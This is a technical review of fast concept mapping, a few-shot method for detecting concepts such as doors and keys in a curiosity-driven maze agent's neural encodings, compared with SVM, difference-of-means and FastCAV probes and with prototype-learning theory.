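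The choice of test images also affects the measured accuracy. For a detector that is right 80% of the time, testing on 500 images gives a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. If the same 500 images are used for all 100 sets of examples, averaging over the sets does not reduce this error. A gap of a point or two between the agent and the classifier would therefore be hard to interpret.

The test's difficulty depends on the images without the concept. It is easier to distinguish a level door from a blank wall than from a green door. If most of the 250 other images show corridors and empty rooms, a pattern that responds equally to every kind of door would still score well as a detector for level doors.

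### Why keys were hard to find

Clay and colleagues suggest that FCM read keys and key doors poorly because the agent's policy had not yet learned to use keys. If an agent never picks up keys on purpose, keys are irrelevant to its behaviour and a key door works like a wall. Training is then unlikely to produce a distinct activation pattern for either.

The curiosity reward makes this plausible. Opening an ordinary door changes the view within a few steps, so the reward arrives soon after the agent approaches the door. The reward for picking up a key arrives much later. Picking it up removes a small object from the picture and changes one number in the list of game facts, but the new room appears only after the agent has carried the key to the right door. For the agent to learn that keys matter, training has to link the surprise of the new room to a choice made many steps earlier.

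Even an agent that earns a reward for each key takes a long time to learn to use them. Pleines and colleagues' agent learned to reach floor 5, where keys become necessary, within the first 10,000 training updates. It then made no progress until about update 20,000, when it showed the first signs that it could solve the puzzle with the two jumps. At the end of training, it still tended to walk through all the accessible space and pick up the key by chance.

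Rarity is a better alternative explanation than the size of the key. Keys and key doors both become important at level 5, so an agent that seldom gets that far receives few pictures of either. Size could explain the poor result for keys, since a small object has less effect on the 256 numbers, but it does not explain the poor result for key doors, which are as large as other doors and fill a good part of the picture from nearby.

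Rarity and lack of use are hard to separate, because an agent that rarely meets keys also has little chance to learn to use them. Pleines and colleagues' training run could help separate them, because for 10,000 updates their agent kept reaching the floor with the key puzzle without making progress on it. A researcher could save copies of the network throughout training and run FCM on each. Detection of keys should improve during the standstill if exposure is enough, or when the agent begins to solve the puzzles if use is what matters. The agent also showed little interest in the blue time orbs, although it met them from the start. If use matters, FCM should read orbs poorly from that agent too.

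If the explanation is correct, failing to find a concept with five labels could suggest that the agent does not use it. But the result for keys alone does not rule out that the agent encodes them in a way FCM misses.

### Curiosity or the tower's own rewards

The tower gives rewards for keys and doors, so if FCM finds keys in an agent that earned those rewards, the result is partly due to the decision to reward keys. The curiosity reward doesn't specify which objects matter, which makes the agent's good results on doors more interesting.

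Clay and colleagues also compared curiosity-driven training with training on the tower's own rewards. They report the outcome only in a plot, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. There are reasons to expect either kind of training to do better.

The tower's rewards have the advantage of leading an agent further up the tower. *Learning Semantically Meaningful Representations Through Embodiment* reports that Clay's earlier agent, which learned from those rewards, reached level 8 on average. That is three levels beyond the point where keys become necessary, so its policy must have made some use of them. If using a concept makes it readable, keys and key doors should be easier to read from the hidden layers of this kind of agent.

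One argument for curiosity rewards is that they get agents moving. Juliani and colleagues expected that even the more generous version of the tower's rewards would often be too rare to learn from easily, and they encouraged researchers to try curiosity and similar signals. Unity's *Solving sparse-reward tasks with Curiosity* describes a task with a rare reward, in which an agent given only that reward walked in small circles within a single room. An agent given only the curiosity reward did not solve the task either, but it learned to move between several rooms. An agent that never leaves its room sees few open doors and gains nothing by telling doors from walls.

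The type of reward therefore changes both which distinctions help the agent and which images it receives during training. A fair comparison should test both agents on the same images, but this does not remove the difference in training images. Removing it would require recording one agent's experience and training another network on it with the other reward. PPO is poorly suited to this because it learns from actions that the current policy has just taken.

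The rewards may also matter less for doors than for keys. Pleines and colleagues noticed that their agent, which earned 0.1 for opening a door, tended to go through doors whether or not it needed to, and sometimes walked back to the start. A curiosity-driven agent can also earn reward by going through doors, because the view changes. These two different rewards can therefore favour the same behaviour and perhaps similar encodings of doors.

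### The encoding and the readout

The classifier can also detect the concepts without FCM, through its own output layer. Clay and colleagues found that this layer detects them better than FCM does from either the agent's encoding or the classifier's. Differences between the encodings cannot explain this advantage, because it remains when FCM and the output layer both use the classifier's encoding. When FCM is used on both encodings, the gap between the agent and the classifier is small.

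One reason is that the output layer and the layers below it learned from millions of labels, while FCM used five per concept, or 30 in all. The preprint gives the larger number as 7.9 million in the text and six million in a caption, so FCM used at least 200,000 times fewer. Assigning six million labels by hand at one per second would take 69 days of nonstop work, though in a simulator software can assign most of them.

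The output layer is also more expressive than FCM. In a standard classifier, it computes a score for each concept from all 256 activations, s = b + Σ vᵢhᵢ, where the weights vᵢ can be negative. For six concepts, that is 6 × 257 = 1,542 adjustable numbers. FCM has ten positive weights per concept and reduces each activation to active or inactive. Training also fitted the classifier's encoding and output layer to each other, whereas FCM used an encoding that had developed for a different kind of readout.

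This affects how to interpret the small gap between the agent and the classifier, because a crude readout can make a rich encoding look no better than a poor one. Suppose one encoding has 50 neurons that respond to doors, each active in 70% of pictures with a door and 20% of pictures without one, independently within each group. Another encoding has only five such neurons. If half the pictures contain a door and FCM's ten pairs come from five neurons in each encoding, FCM with a threshold of 20% is right about 89% of the time for both. Counting the active neurons would be right more than 99.9% of the time with the first encoding, but could not improve much on FCM with the second.

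The result supports only the claim that, with five labels and FCM, most of the six concepts are about as easy to find in the agent's encoding as in the classifier's. Showing that the two encodings contain equally good information about doors would require fitting the same flexible readout to both with plenty of labels and checking whether the agent's results were still close to the classifier's.

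The limited claim is the useful one, though, for someone who wants a detector for a particular agent, because they have few labels and cannot retrain the agent as a classifier. If five examples are enough to detect doors from the agent's encoding, they save work, regardless of what a larger effort might have found in it.

### How hard was the competition?

All three networks, with four layers up to the encoding, are much smaller than those researchers use when they want to recognise objects as well as possible. *Curious Representation Learning for Embodied Intelligence* (2021) describes a curiosity-driven agent that explored scans of real buildings for 10 million interactions using a ResNet50, a standard image network with 50 layers. A classifier of that size, trained on the same millions of labels, might have set a much higher standard for the tower agent.

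Using the same small layers for all conditions is still the right choice for comparing training tasks. With a larger classifier, it would be unclear whether a difference came from the labels or from the extra layers. But the comparison then shows only whether the agent encodes doors and keys as well as a small network with this particular design.

In the same work on curious representations, the researchers found it crucial to freeze the image encoder when training agents on later tasks, because the training signal from interactive tasks is noisy. The tower agent learned its encoding from this kind of signal, so it is more surprising that it came close to a classifier trained with a label for every picture. However, a small network in a simple maze may be easier to train this way than a large one in a realistic building.

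The first step of FCM, which reduces each neuron's activation to whether it is above its average, could put some of the networks at a disadvantage. Suppose that a neuron's activation is 0.8 when there is a door, 0.6 when there is an orb and 0.1 otherwise, with an average of 0.2. FCM would treat the neuron as active for both doors and orbs and lose the difference between them, while a readout that used the activation level could separate them with a cutoff at 0.7. This step may lose less information in a sparse code, where neurons are mostly either near zero or clearly active. If the autoencoder spreads its information over many neurons at intermediate levels, part of the agent's lead over it may arise because the agent's code suits the readout better. The reason for the lead doesn't matter to someone who only wants to use FCM, but it matters for the claim that acting in the maze produced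 a better encoding than redrawing pictures of it.

The training images are another problem for that claim. Clay explains that a trained agent collected the images for the earlier autoencoder and classifier as it moved through the tower, and the classifier in the FCM experiments also learned from images an agent had collected. This is fair in one respect, since a classifier trained on images from random camera positions would have seen a different mix of scenes. But the classifier also benefited from the agent's exploration. A trained agent walks up to doors and goes through them, so its images contain many close, well-centred doors. The comparison can show what happens when a network learns to act, to reconstruct images or to label them, given images of this kind, but not how a classifier would do without an agent to collect them.

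The autoencoder is also a rather weak baseline. It is trained mainly to get walls and floors right, because doors and keys count only in proportion to the pixels they cover. Other ways of learning without labels do not have this bias. For example, a network can be trained to recognise when two crops come from the same picture, which favours features that distinguish the picture from others. If such a network had matched the agent, it would have been hard to argue that the agent's actions explained its advantage over the autoencoder.

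The most serious omission is a control network with the same layers but random, untrained weights. Random filters will still pass some of the difference between a picture with a large green area and one without it to the 256 numbers. Without this control, it is unclear how much of the agent's performance comes from what it learned. The random binary vectors cannot replace it, because they contain no information about the picture. The autoencoder is a better substitute, but it could in principle do worse than an untrained network if learning to redraw walls made it stop encoding small objects.

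A test on the raw pixels would have been useful for a similar reason. Level doors carry a yellow arrow and ordinary doors are green, so a simple count of coloured pixels might detect some doors well, although the varying light in the tower makes this harder. If colour counts did well on the same concepts that FCM reads well from the agent, and badly on keys, colour could explain the pattern of results without any reference to how the agent uses these objects.

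No other group appears to have published a replication of the four-way comparison. The closest later work in the same tower is *Sensorimotor Affordances in a Global Latent Workspace* (Kuske and VanRullen, 2025), which cites Clay and colleagues as an inspiration. Kuske and VanRullen trained an agent for 10 million steps, by which time it typically reached level 4, and collected 850,000 pictures, each paired with the action the agent took. A variational autoencoder, which is an autoencoder that also learns to spread its codes smoothly, compressed each picture to 64 numbers. Another network then learned to translate between these codes and the actions through a shared list of 32 numbers.

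In the shared code, pictures formed distinct groups according to whether the agent would walk forward or backward, move sideways or jump, though the groups for turning were less clear. The autoencoder's own code separated them less well. When Kuske and VanRullen translated pictures into actions, 74% of the results matched what the agent had done. This fits the idea that linking pictures to actions reorganises how the pictures are encoded. But they trained the shared code to match pictures with actions, so some grouping by action was expected, and the code belonged to this additional network, not to the agent. They did not use FCM or test for doors and keys.

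## How does fast concept mapping compare with a support-vector-machine probe?

Researchers who fit a linear probe for a concept usually use a classifier called a support vector machine (SVM). Unlike FCM, an SVM needs negative examples, but it can also use information that FCM discards. Clay and colleagues compared the two using only a handful of labels, which makes any probe easy to misjudge.

### The widest gap between two groups

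A linear SVM treats each encoding as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. It gives every point a score,

s(h) = w · h + b

where w contains one weight for each neuron, w · h is the sum of the activations multiplied by their weights, and b is a constant. A positive score means that the concept is present. The points with a score of exactly zero form a flat boundary, the separating plane.

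If one plane separates the positive examples from the negative ones, countless others do too. The SVM picks the plane that is as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides. If the weights are scaled so that these nearest examples score +1 and −1, the gap between the two groups, called the margin, has a width of 2/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. The margin is therefore widest when ‖w‖ is smallest. With two neurons, one positive example at (2, 2) and one negative at (0, 0), the solution is w = (0.5, 0.5) with a bias of b = −1. The boundary runs halfway between the points, and the margin equals the distance between them, 2.83.

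The usual version of the SVM tolerates some examples on the wrong side. With yₖ = +1 for a positive example and −1 for a negative one, it minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σ ξₖ, subject to yₖ(w · hₖ + b) ≥ 1 − ξₖ and ξₖ ≥ 0

Here ξₖ is the amount by which example k falls short of its side of the margin, and the regularisation constant C sets how heavily the SVM penalises these shortfalls. A large C makes the SVM fit every label if possible, including any wrong ones, while a small C keeps the weights small and the margin wide but allows some misfits.

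The SVM's weight vector always has the form w = Σ αₖyₖhₖ, with each αₖ between 0 and C. The examples with αₖ above zero are the support vectors, and the rest could be deleted without moving the separating plane. With ten labelled pictures, ten αₖ values determine all 256 weights. A neuron that outputs zero in all ten pictures gets a weight of zero, even if it reliably responds to doors in other pictures. FCM likewise misses neurons that are inactive in its five examples.

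### Why ten pictures can always be separated

An SVM can classify all ten of its training pictures correctly without having learned anything about doors. Each picture gives one equation, w · hₖ + b = yₖ, so there are ten equations in 257 unknowns. As long as the ten points are in general position (roughly, no point lies on a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface through a few of the others), the equations have a solution for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible labellings. Each solution gives a plane that classifies all ten pictures correctly, so the SVM could reach 100% training accuracy even if the labels were assigned by coin toss.

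Nine neurons would already be enough for a linear probe to fit any labelling of ten examples. With only two neurons, a straight line can produce 92 of the 1,024 possible labellings, or 9%, so a perfect fit would be at least mildly surprising.

Preferring a wide margin narrows the choice of plane, but it doesn't show whether the labels mean anything. Only a test on labelled pictures left out of the fit can show that. FCM needs the same test, because ten pairs will always have the highest counts, whatever the five pictures have in common.

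### Five labels against ten

In an appendix, Clay and colleagues compare FCM with an SVM on the agent's encodings. FCM received five positive examples, and the SVM received five positives and five negatives. They repeated this with 100 random sets of examples and show the results in a box plot, but they don't give numbers or say which method did better in the text.

The SVM had an apparent advantage over fast concept mapping because it used ten labels instead of five. How much work the extra five, all negatives, take to collect depends on how common the concept is. If keys are visible in 2% of pictures, five random pictures will contain no key 90% of the time, so a researcher could use them as negatives with almost no checking. If doors are visible in half of all pictures, five random pictures will contain no door only 3% of the time, so someone has to check them.

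Clay and colleagues had already tuned FCM's settings with more than five labelled pictures, which gave it an advantage not reflected in the label count. The SVM sets its cutoff, b, from the ten labels it receives. The user must also choose C, but when a plane can separate the examples, any large enough C gives the same plane, so an untuned SVM with a large C is a reasonable default.

The more concepts FCM's settings are reused for, the less its tuning labels matter. Suppose the tuning took 500 labelled pictures. For a single concept, FCM would then need 505 labels, compared with ten for the SVM. For 100 concepts in the same maze, the tuning would add only five labels per concept, so both methods would need ten labels per concept.

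A more informative experiment would give both methods ten labels, so that FCM could use ten positives, and would fix FCM's settings on concepts outside the test. It should also include an SVM trained on five positives and a few hundred unchecked random pictures, since FCM also relies on a large unlabelled sample.

### A neuron that is active in every example

Negative examples help rule out neurons that are often active but have nothing to do with the concept. Clay and colleagues report that the most frequently active neuron in the agent's encoding was active in about 55% of frames. If that neuron is unrelated to doors, it will still be active in all five pictures in about 5% of random sets of five door pictures, and in at least four of the five in about 25%.

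For example, a small network might have one such background neuron, B, and three door neurons, 1, 2 and 3, with every activation either 0 or 1. The five positive examples activate {B, 1}, {B, 2}, {B, 3}, {B, 1, 2} and {B, 1, 3}. Three of the five negative examples activate only B, and the other two activate none of the four neurons.

FCM counts the pair B-1 three times, B-2 and B-3 twice each, and 1-2 and 1-3 once each. With N = 3, it keeps the three pairs that contain B, the background neuron, with weights of 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7, so every detection requires B to be active.

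The SVM has to give {B} a score of −1 or lower and {B, 1} a score of +1 or higher. They differ only in neuron 1, so its weight must be at least 2, and the same applies to neurons 2 and 3. The smallest weights that meet all the conditions are 2 for each door neuron and 0 for B, with b = −1. B has no effect on the detector's score because of the negatives in which it is active.

A third readout, which falls between these two, uses the average positive encoding minus the average negative one as its weights. B is active in all the positives and 60% of the negatives, so its weight is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The weights for neurons 1, 2 and 3 are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4. With the cutoff halfway between the two averages, a picture is classified as positive if its weighted total is more than 0.66.

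| Active neurons in the new picture | Door in view | FCM evidence (needs 0.20) | Difference of means (needs more than 0.66) | SVM score (needs more than 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | yes | 0, missed | 1.4, found | +5, found |
| 2 | yes | 0, missed | 0.4, missed | +1, found |
| B, 2 | yes | 0.29, found | 0.8, found | +1, found |
| B | no | 0, correct | 0.4, correct | −1, correct |

Fast concept mapping (FCM) misses a door that activates all three door neurons, because B is inactive. Keeping all five pairs instead of three would raise that door's score to 0.22, just enough to pass, but a door that activates only neurons 1 and 2 would still fail with 0.11.

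FCM needs pairs, so one background neuron cannot cause a false positive by itself, but two can. If a second background neuron, A, is always active together with B, the pair A-B has the highest count, five, and about 0.24 of the evidence even when FCM keeps every pair it has seen. FCM would then detect a door in an empty room that activates A and B. The SVM would give both neurons a weight of zero because they are active in three of its negative examples.

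The SVM also depends on which negatives happen to be sampled. If B had been inactive in all five, which happens about 2% of the time for a neuron active in 55% of frames, the SVM would have given B a weight of 1.5 and each door neuron 0.5. An empty room with B active would then score +0.5, and the SVM would classify it as containing a door. More negatives make this less likely.

### What each readout can use

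| | FCM | Difference of means | Linear SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples | positives only | positives and negatives | positives and negatives |
| How far above its average a neuron is | ignored | used | used |
| Whether an activation is above or below zero | ignored | used | used |
| Active neurons that count against the concept | impossible | possible | possible |
| Specific combinations of neurons | pairs | none | none |
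| Weight of each neuron | from its counts with other neurons | from its own averages | from all neurons together |

FCM ignores the sign of a neuron's output because it uses absolute values. If a neuron output +1 for doors, −1 for orbs and 0 for everything else, FCM would treat it as active for both objects, while a linear probe could distinguish the two.

Using the activation levels also has the drawback that irrelevant neurons can get too much weight if their activations vary widely. Suppose neuron 1 outputs 0.1 more when there is a door and otherwise hardly varies, while neuron 2 has nothing to do with doors but fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.5. For neuron 2, the difference between two averages of five pictures is typically about 0.32 away from zero by chance, so the irrelevant neuron gets about three times the weight of the useful one. FCM avoids this by giving each neuron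 its own cutoff. Dividing each activation by that neuron's standard deviation gives a linear probe similar protection, and requires the same kind of unlabelled sample that FCM needs for its averages.

Because FCM uses pairs of neurons, it can separate some concepts that no linear probe can. Suppose that doors activate neurons {1, 2} in one visual theme and {3, 4} in another, while orbs activate {1, 3} or {2, 4}. For a linear probe to separate them, w₁ + w₂ + b and w₃ + w₄ + b would have to be positive, while w₁ + w₃ + b and w₂ + w₄ + b would have to be negative. This is impossible because the first two expressions and the last two have the same sum, w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ + 2b. From one example of each kind of door, FCM keeps the pairs 1-2 and 3-4, so both kinds of orb score zero.

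We don't know how often the agent's neurons work like this. Fong and Vedaldi found that image classifiers commonly share neurons between objects, but the example needs a precise kind of sharing. An SVM could also handle the example if its inputs were the products of all pairs of activations rather than the activations themselves, but it would then have 32,640 inputs, making it even easier to overfit ten labels.

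### Two averages and a subtraction

The difference of means is the simplest of the three methods, and recent work on image classifiers suggests that it often performs almost as well as more complex ones. In that field, the weights of a linear probe, scaled to a length of 1, are called a concept activation vector (CAV). Kim and colleagues introduced the term in 2018 and computed the vectors with linear SVMs, using random images as negatives instead of images checked to lack the concept.

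A CAV points in the direction the encoding moves as the concept becomes more pronounced, so it can also be used to test how the concept affects the network's output. Let v be the CAV for stripes and g the gradient of the "zebra" output, which lists how much the output would change for a small increase in each activation. If g · v is positive, a small step towards stripes would raise the zebra score. Kim and colleagues measure the share of zebra pictures for which this is true. The same test could be used to check whether a small step towards "door" makes the tower agent more likely to walk forward. FCM does not supply such a direction. Its evidence jumps when a neuron crosses its cutoff and is constant everywhere else, so it has no useful gradient.

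Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, replaced the SVM with averages. Their method takes the mean encoding of the concept pictures, μ_c, and the mean of all the pictures, including the random ones. The CAV points from the overall mean to the concept mean. If there are as many random pictures as concept pictures, with a mean of μ_r, the overall mean is halfway between the two groups and

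v ∝ μ_c − (μ_c + μ_r)/2 = (μ_c − μ_r)/2

The cutoff lies at the overall mean, so the method classifies a new encoding by which of the two averages, called prototypes, is closer.

The argument that fast concept mapping matches an SVM starts from Fisher's discriminant, whose weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹(μ_c − μ_r). The matrix Σ describes how activations vary, individually and together, within each group. Its inverse reduces the weight of neurons that vary a lot. If two neurons differ equally between the groups, but one has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the other 2, Fisher's method gives the first 16 times the weight of the second.

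The match then rests on several conditions:

- Encodings in each group follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, and the groups are equally large.
- Within each group, the encodings vary equally in all directions. Σ then has no effect on the direction, and Fisher's discriminant reduces to the difference of means.
- There are far more neurons than examples, so that most examples become support vectors. This matters because an earlier result by Shashua showed that an SVM gives the same direction as Fisher's discriminant computed on the support vectors alone.

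Schmalwasser and colleagues call these assumptions strong. They checked the last one on seven large image networks, with 50 concept pictures and 50 random ones. Between 52 and 88% of the concept pictures were support vectors, as were 79 to almost 100% of the random ones.

The tower agent probably violates the second condition. *Learning Semantically Meaningful Representations Through Embodiment* reports that three directions accounted for 47% of the variation in the earlier agent's encodings, whereas three would account for 1.2% if variation were equal in all 256 directions. The 47% was measured across all pictures together, not separately for pictures with and without a door, but such a large imbalance is unlikely to disappear within each group.

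A small enough constant C leads to the same method without any of these conditions, provided there are equally many positives and negatives. Every αₖ then rises to its upper limit, and for five of each, the SVM's weights are w = 5C(μ_c − μ_r), where μ_r is now the mean of the negatives. The SVM's direction is therefore exactly the difference of means. In the toy case, this direction gives the background neuron two thirds of the weight of neuron 1, whereas with any C of 2 or more, the background neuron's weight is zero.

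The two methods agreed well in practice. Schmalwasser and colleagues fitted CAVs for 48 kinds of pattern, such as "striped", using 60 pictures of the pattern and 60 random pictures for each. On pictures left out of the fit, FastCAV was right 82 to 95% of the time, depending on the network. Both methods finished in seven networks, and FastCAV was one or two percentage points more accurate than the SVM in six of them and three points less accurate in the other. The average cosine similarity between the two methods' directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.81 and 0.90.

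FastCAV's directions also changed less with the choice of random pictures. Their average similarity to each other ranged from 0.60 to 0.83, compared with 0.22 to 0.45 for the SVM's. Part of that gap comes from the SVM software, which used a randomised search and could produce a different direction each time.

Ignoring Σ appears to help when data are scarce, even if the variation is unequal. The full version of Fisher's discriminant, which estimates Σ from the same 120 pictures, reached 72% on the network ResNet50, against 89% for FastCAV, and 63% on another network, RegNetY, against 97%. But logistic regression, another common linear probe, did three points better than FastCAV on ResNet50 and four points better on ConvNeXt-XXL.

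FastCAV was on average 46 times as fast as the SVM, and at most 64 times as fast. For the layer before ResNet50's output, which has about 100,000 activations, computing one CAV took 0.3 seconds with FastCAV and 13.8 seconds with the SVM. That made it practical to recompute the CAVs after every round of training and track how the network learned its concepts. On the tower agent, with ten encodings of 256 numbers, either method takes negligible time, so speed is no reason to prefer FastCAV there. A better reason is its simplicity, since it has no C to choose and the calculation is easy to check.

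None of this shows how the methods rank with five examples. Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend at least 60 per concept and did not test FCM. Still, it would have been useful for Clay and colleagues to include the difference of means in their appendix. It uses the same ten labels as the SVM, so comparing the two would show whether the SVM's more elaborate fit helps. If FCM beat both, the likely reason would be its use of pairs or its yes-or-no activations.

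### Small networks as probes

A probe can also be a more flexible model, such as a small neural network. *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies Towards Explainable AI* (de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite, 2021) introduced mapping networks, which are small neural networks that take the activations of a larger, frozen network and predict one named concept. A mapping network has either a single neuron or layers of 10, 5 and 1 neurons.

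The larger networks here were three classifiers for schematic drawings of trains. Each was trained on 25,000 pictures to recognise one type of train from the lengths of its wagons and the shapes inside them. For each of 11 concepts, such as "has a long wagon", a mapping network had 800 labelled pictures for training and 200 for choosing between versions. Those 1,000 labels per concept are 200 times as many as FCM's five, and the final test used another 1,000.

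De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite found that concepts relevant to a classifier's task were generally the easiest to read from it. They could not extract "has an open-roof car", which was irrelevant to all three types of train, from any of the classifiers. This supports Clay and colleagues' explanation for the poor results on keys, because extraction failed even with hundreds of labels and a flexible probe. However, one classifier encoded whether a train was long, although its task did not require it, because most trains of the type it had to recognise happened to be long.

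They also trained separate image networks to recognise the same concepts directly from the pictures. With equal numbers of labels, the mapping networks were usually more accurate, especially when labels were few. The tower experiments did not include this comparison, so they don't show whether training on five labels gives higher accuracy with the agent's encoding than with the raw pixels.

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite argue that linear probes are generally not enough for concepts that people define. Their results are weaker evidence for this than they might seem, because they used 200 validation pictures to choose between a larger mapping network and one with a single neuron, which is itself a linear probe. The accuracy figures therefore don't show how often the extra layers were needed. Extra layers also need more labels. On the tower agent's 256 activations, the larger network would have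 2,631 parameters, or 263 per label with five positive and five negative labels. A linear probe would have 26 per label, which is already enough to fit any labels.

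## Why can a handful of examples be enough, and when is it not?

Ten labels are far too few to determine 256 weights, but a readout fitted to ten encodings can still classify most new pictures correctly if the encodings are arranged favourably. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, worked out which arrangements are favourable. Their theory uses a few measurable properties of the encodings to predict how accurate the difference-of-means readout will be with any number of labels. It also identifies concepts for which more labels hardly help.

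### Clouds and prototypes

The encodings of all pictures of keys form a cloud of points around their average, and those of level doors form another. A researcher with m labelled pictures of each concept can estimate each cloud's centre by averaging that concept's m encodings. These two averages are the prototypes, and a new picture gets the label of the prototype nearer to its encoding. Sorscher and colleagues call this method prototype learning.

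The readout can go wrong in two ways. First, the prototypes may lie away from the true centres because they come from only a few pictures. This error shrinks as m grows. Second, the new picture may be an unusual example of its concept that lies closer to the wrong centre, and adding more labels does not fix this.

### The signal-to-noise ratio

For two concepts a and b, the theory predicts the share of pictures of a that the readout mistakes for b. That share is H(SNR), where SNR is a signal-to-noise ratio and H(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds x. A ratio of 0 means 50% errors, a ratio of 1 means 16% and a ratio of 2 means 2.3%. The main terms of the ratio are

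SNR = ½ · [S + (R_b²/R_a² − 1)/m] / √(1/(D·m) + O_b/m + O_a)

- **Signal, S.** This is the squared distance between the two centres, divided by R_a², the average squared distance of a's pictures from their own centre. Clouds that are far apart for their size are easier to separate.
- **Difference in size, R_b²/R_a² − 1.** The prototype of a wide cloud tends to land further from its true centre, so the prototype of a compact cloud wins some of the wide cloud's pictures. If S is 0.5 and b has half the variance of a, one label per concept gives a numerator of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the readout does no better on pictures of a than a coin toss. Five labels raise the numerator to 0.4.
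- **Dimension, D.** If pᵢ is the share of a's variance along its i-th axis, D = 1/Σpᵢ². A cloud that spreads equally along 20 axes has a dimension of 20. In a cloud with few axes, a new picture and a badly placed prototype often deviate along the same axis, which distorts the distance between them. With many axes, such coincidences mostly cancel out.
- **Overlap, O_a and O_b.** Each is S multiplied by the share of that cloud's variance that lies along the line joining the two centres. Variation along this line moves pictures towards the other concept, while variation at right angles to it does not.

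All the terms except S and O_a are divided by m, so they approach zero as the number of labels grows, and the ratio approaches ½S/√O_a. This is the distance from a's centre to the halfway point, in standard deviations of a's cloud along the line.

The difference in size can have a large effect. Given one example each of two flowers, plumbago and prairie gentian, Sorscher and colleagues' readout recognised 87% of the prairie gentians but only 44% of the plumbagos, which is worse than guessing.

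### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from any network. Two clouds have the same size and a signal of 0.5. With a dimension of 20, both overlaps at 0.01 and five labels per concept, the ratio is

0.25 / √(0.01 + 0.002 + 0.01) = 1.69

and the error is 4.6%. If both overlaps are 0.1, the ratio is 0.25 / √(0.01 + 0.02 + 0.1) = 0.69 and the error is 24%.

| Clouds (signal 0.5) | 1 label per concept | 5 labels | 50 labels | Unlimited labels |
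|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension 20, overlaps 0.01 | 83% | 95% | 99% | 99.4% |
| Dimension 20, overlaps 0.1 | 69% | 76% | 78% | 79% |
| Dimension 5, overlaps 0.01 | 70% | 86% | 98% | 99.4% |

With one label per concept, accuracy is about equally poor whether the dimension is low or the overlap is high. Fifty labels almost make up for the low dimension, but raise accuracy by only nine percentage points when the overlap is high.

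A signal of 0.5 means that the distance between the clouds' centres is only 0.71 times the typical distance of a picture from its own centre. The readout still works in the first row because just 2% of each cloud's variance lies along the line between the centres, compared with 20% in the second row.

The formula leaves out some smaller terms, and one of them matters if both clouds spread along the same axes. For two clouds of identical shape, this term adds another 1/(D·m) under the square root, which would lower the 95% in the first row to about 92%. Pictures from one maze probably vary in similar ways, for example in lighting, whichever object they show.

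The 79% limit applies to prototypes, and another linear readout may exceed it. Suppose neuron 1 outputs the scene's brightness, plus 1 if there is a key, and neuron 2 outputs the brightness alone. If the average brightness is the same with and without a key, the two centres differ only in neuron 1, so the prototype readout ignores neuron 2. If brightness is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, this readout is right 69% of the time, even with unlimited labels. An SVM can learn to subtract neuron 2 from neuron 1 and make no errors.

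To outperform a prototype detector, an SVM needs enough examples to show how each concept's activations vary. In Sorscher and colleagues' tests on a trained image network, prototypes and SVMs did about equally well with up to roughly eight examples per concept, and SVMs did better with more. So if a prototype detector stops improving, it is worth trying an SVM on the same labels before concluding that the encoding lacks the concept.

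### Results from vision networks

Sorscher and colleagues tested the theory on ResNet50, a network trained to classify photographs into 1,000 categories. They froze its weights and used prototypes from its last hidden layer to tell apart every pair of 1,000 other categories, such as coatis and numbats. Average accuracy was 92.0% with one example per category and 98.6% with five.

With five examples, the same readout reached only about 56% on an untrained ResNet50 and 66% on the raw pixels, where guessing gives 50%. The readout was equally simple in all three cases, so the high accuracy on the trained network must come from what that network learned. But the average accuracy is high partly because most pairs drawn from 1,000 categories are as different as a gorilla and a power line. Closely related pairs were much harder to tell apart.

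The formula predicted the error for individual pairs well, both here and in recordings from 168 sites in the macaque visual cortex. The number of sites is closer to the 256 neurons in the maze agent's layer than ResNet50's 2,048 is. With five examples, accuracy on pairs drawn from 64 computer-generated objects was 84% using those recordings and 93% using ResNet50's encodings of the same images.

ResNet50's original training used category labels, which the maze agent never had. *Exploring internal representations of self-supervised networks* (Kataoka, Nagano and Oizumi, 2025) compared a network trained with labels to one trained without them. Both had the same 18-layer design and were trained on small photographs from 50 categories. The network trained without labels learned to match crops and other altered versions of the same photograph.

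Prototypes built from ten examples of each category reached about 89% accuracy on pairs from 50 new categories in the best layer of the network trained without labels, and about 90% in the best layer of the network trained with labels. A second method of training without labels gave lower accuracy, so the training task matters.

This supports the idea that a network can arrange its encodings by category before it receives any labels, though the support is weaker for curiosity-driven agents. Kataoka and colleagues suggest that an animal's own movements could supply the altered views, since walking towards an object has much the same effect as cropping a photograph. The maze agent also moves, but its training doesn't directly reward similar encodings for two views of one door. It may learn them if the same action is useful in both views.

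The untrained ResNet50 also gives some idea of how an untrained copy of the agent, the control missing from the maze experiments, might have done. The ResNet50's encodings were worse than the raw pixels, so random layers can make a concept harder to detect. But an untrained agent could do considerably better than 56%, because it has only four layers up to the encoding and a large green door is easier to detect than the difference between two unfamiliar mammals.

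### Spread along the line between two concepts

More recent work supports the theory's emphasis on overlap. In *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026) trained image networks without labels, using four methods, and tracked how the clouds changed. The overall spread fell only modestly and sometimes rose for a while, but the variance along the line between two centres, divided by the squared distance between them, fell from roughly 0.5–2 to roughly 0.03–0.13. For Gaussian clouds, that would raise the limit on prototype accuracy from 64–76% to 92% or more.

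Luthra and colleagues also proved a bound that does not assume the clouds are Gaussian. When the centres are known exactly, the error for a pair is at most 4V/(1 + 4V), where V is the ratio they tracked. In the first row of the worked example, V is 0.04, so the bound is 14%, whereas the Gaussian formula gives an error of 0.6%. The theory's low error estimates for well-arranged concepts therefore depend largely on the assumption that extreme examples are rare.

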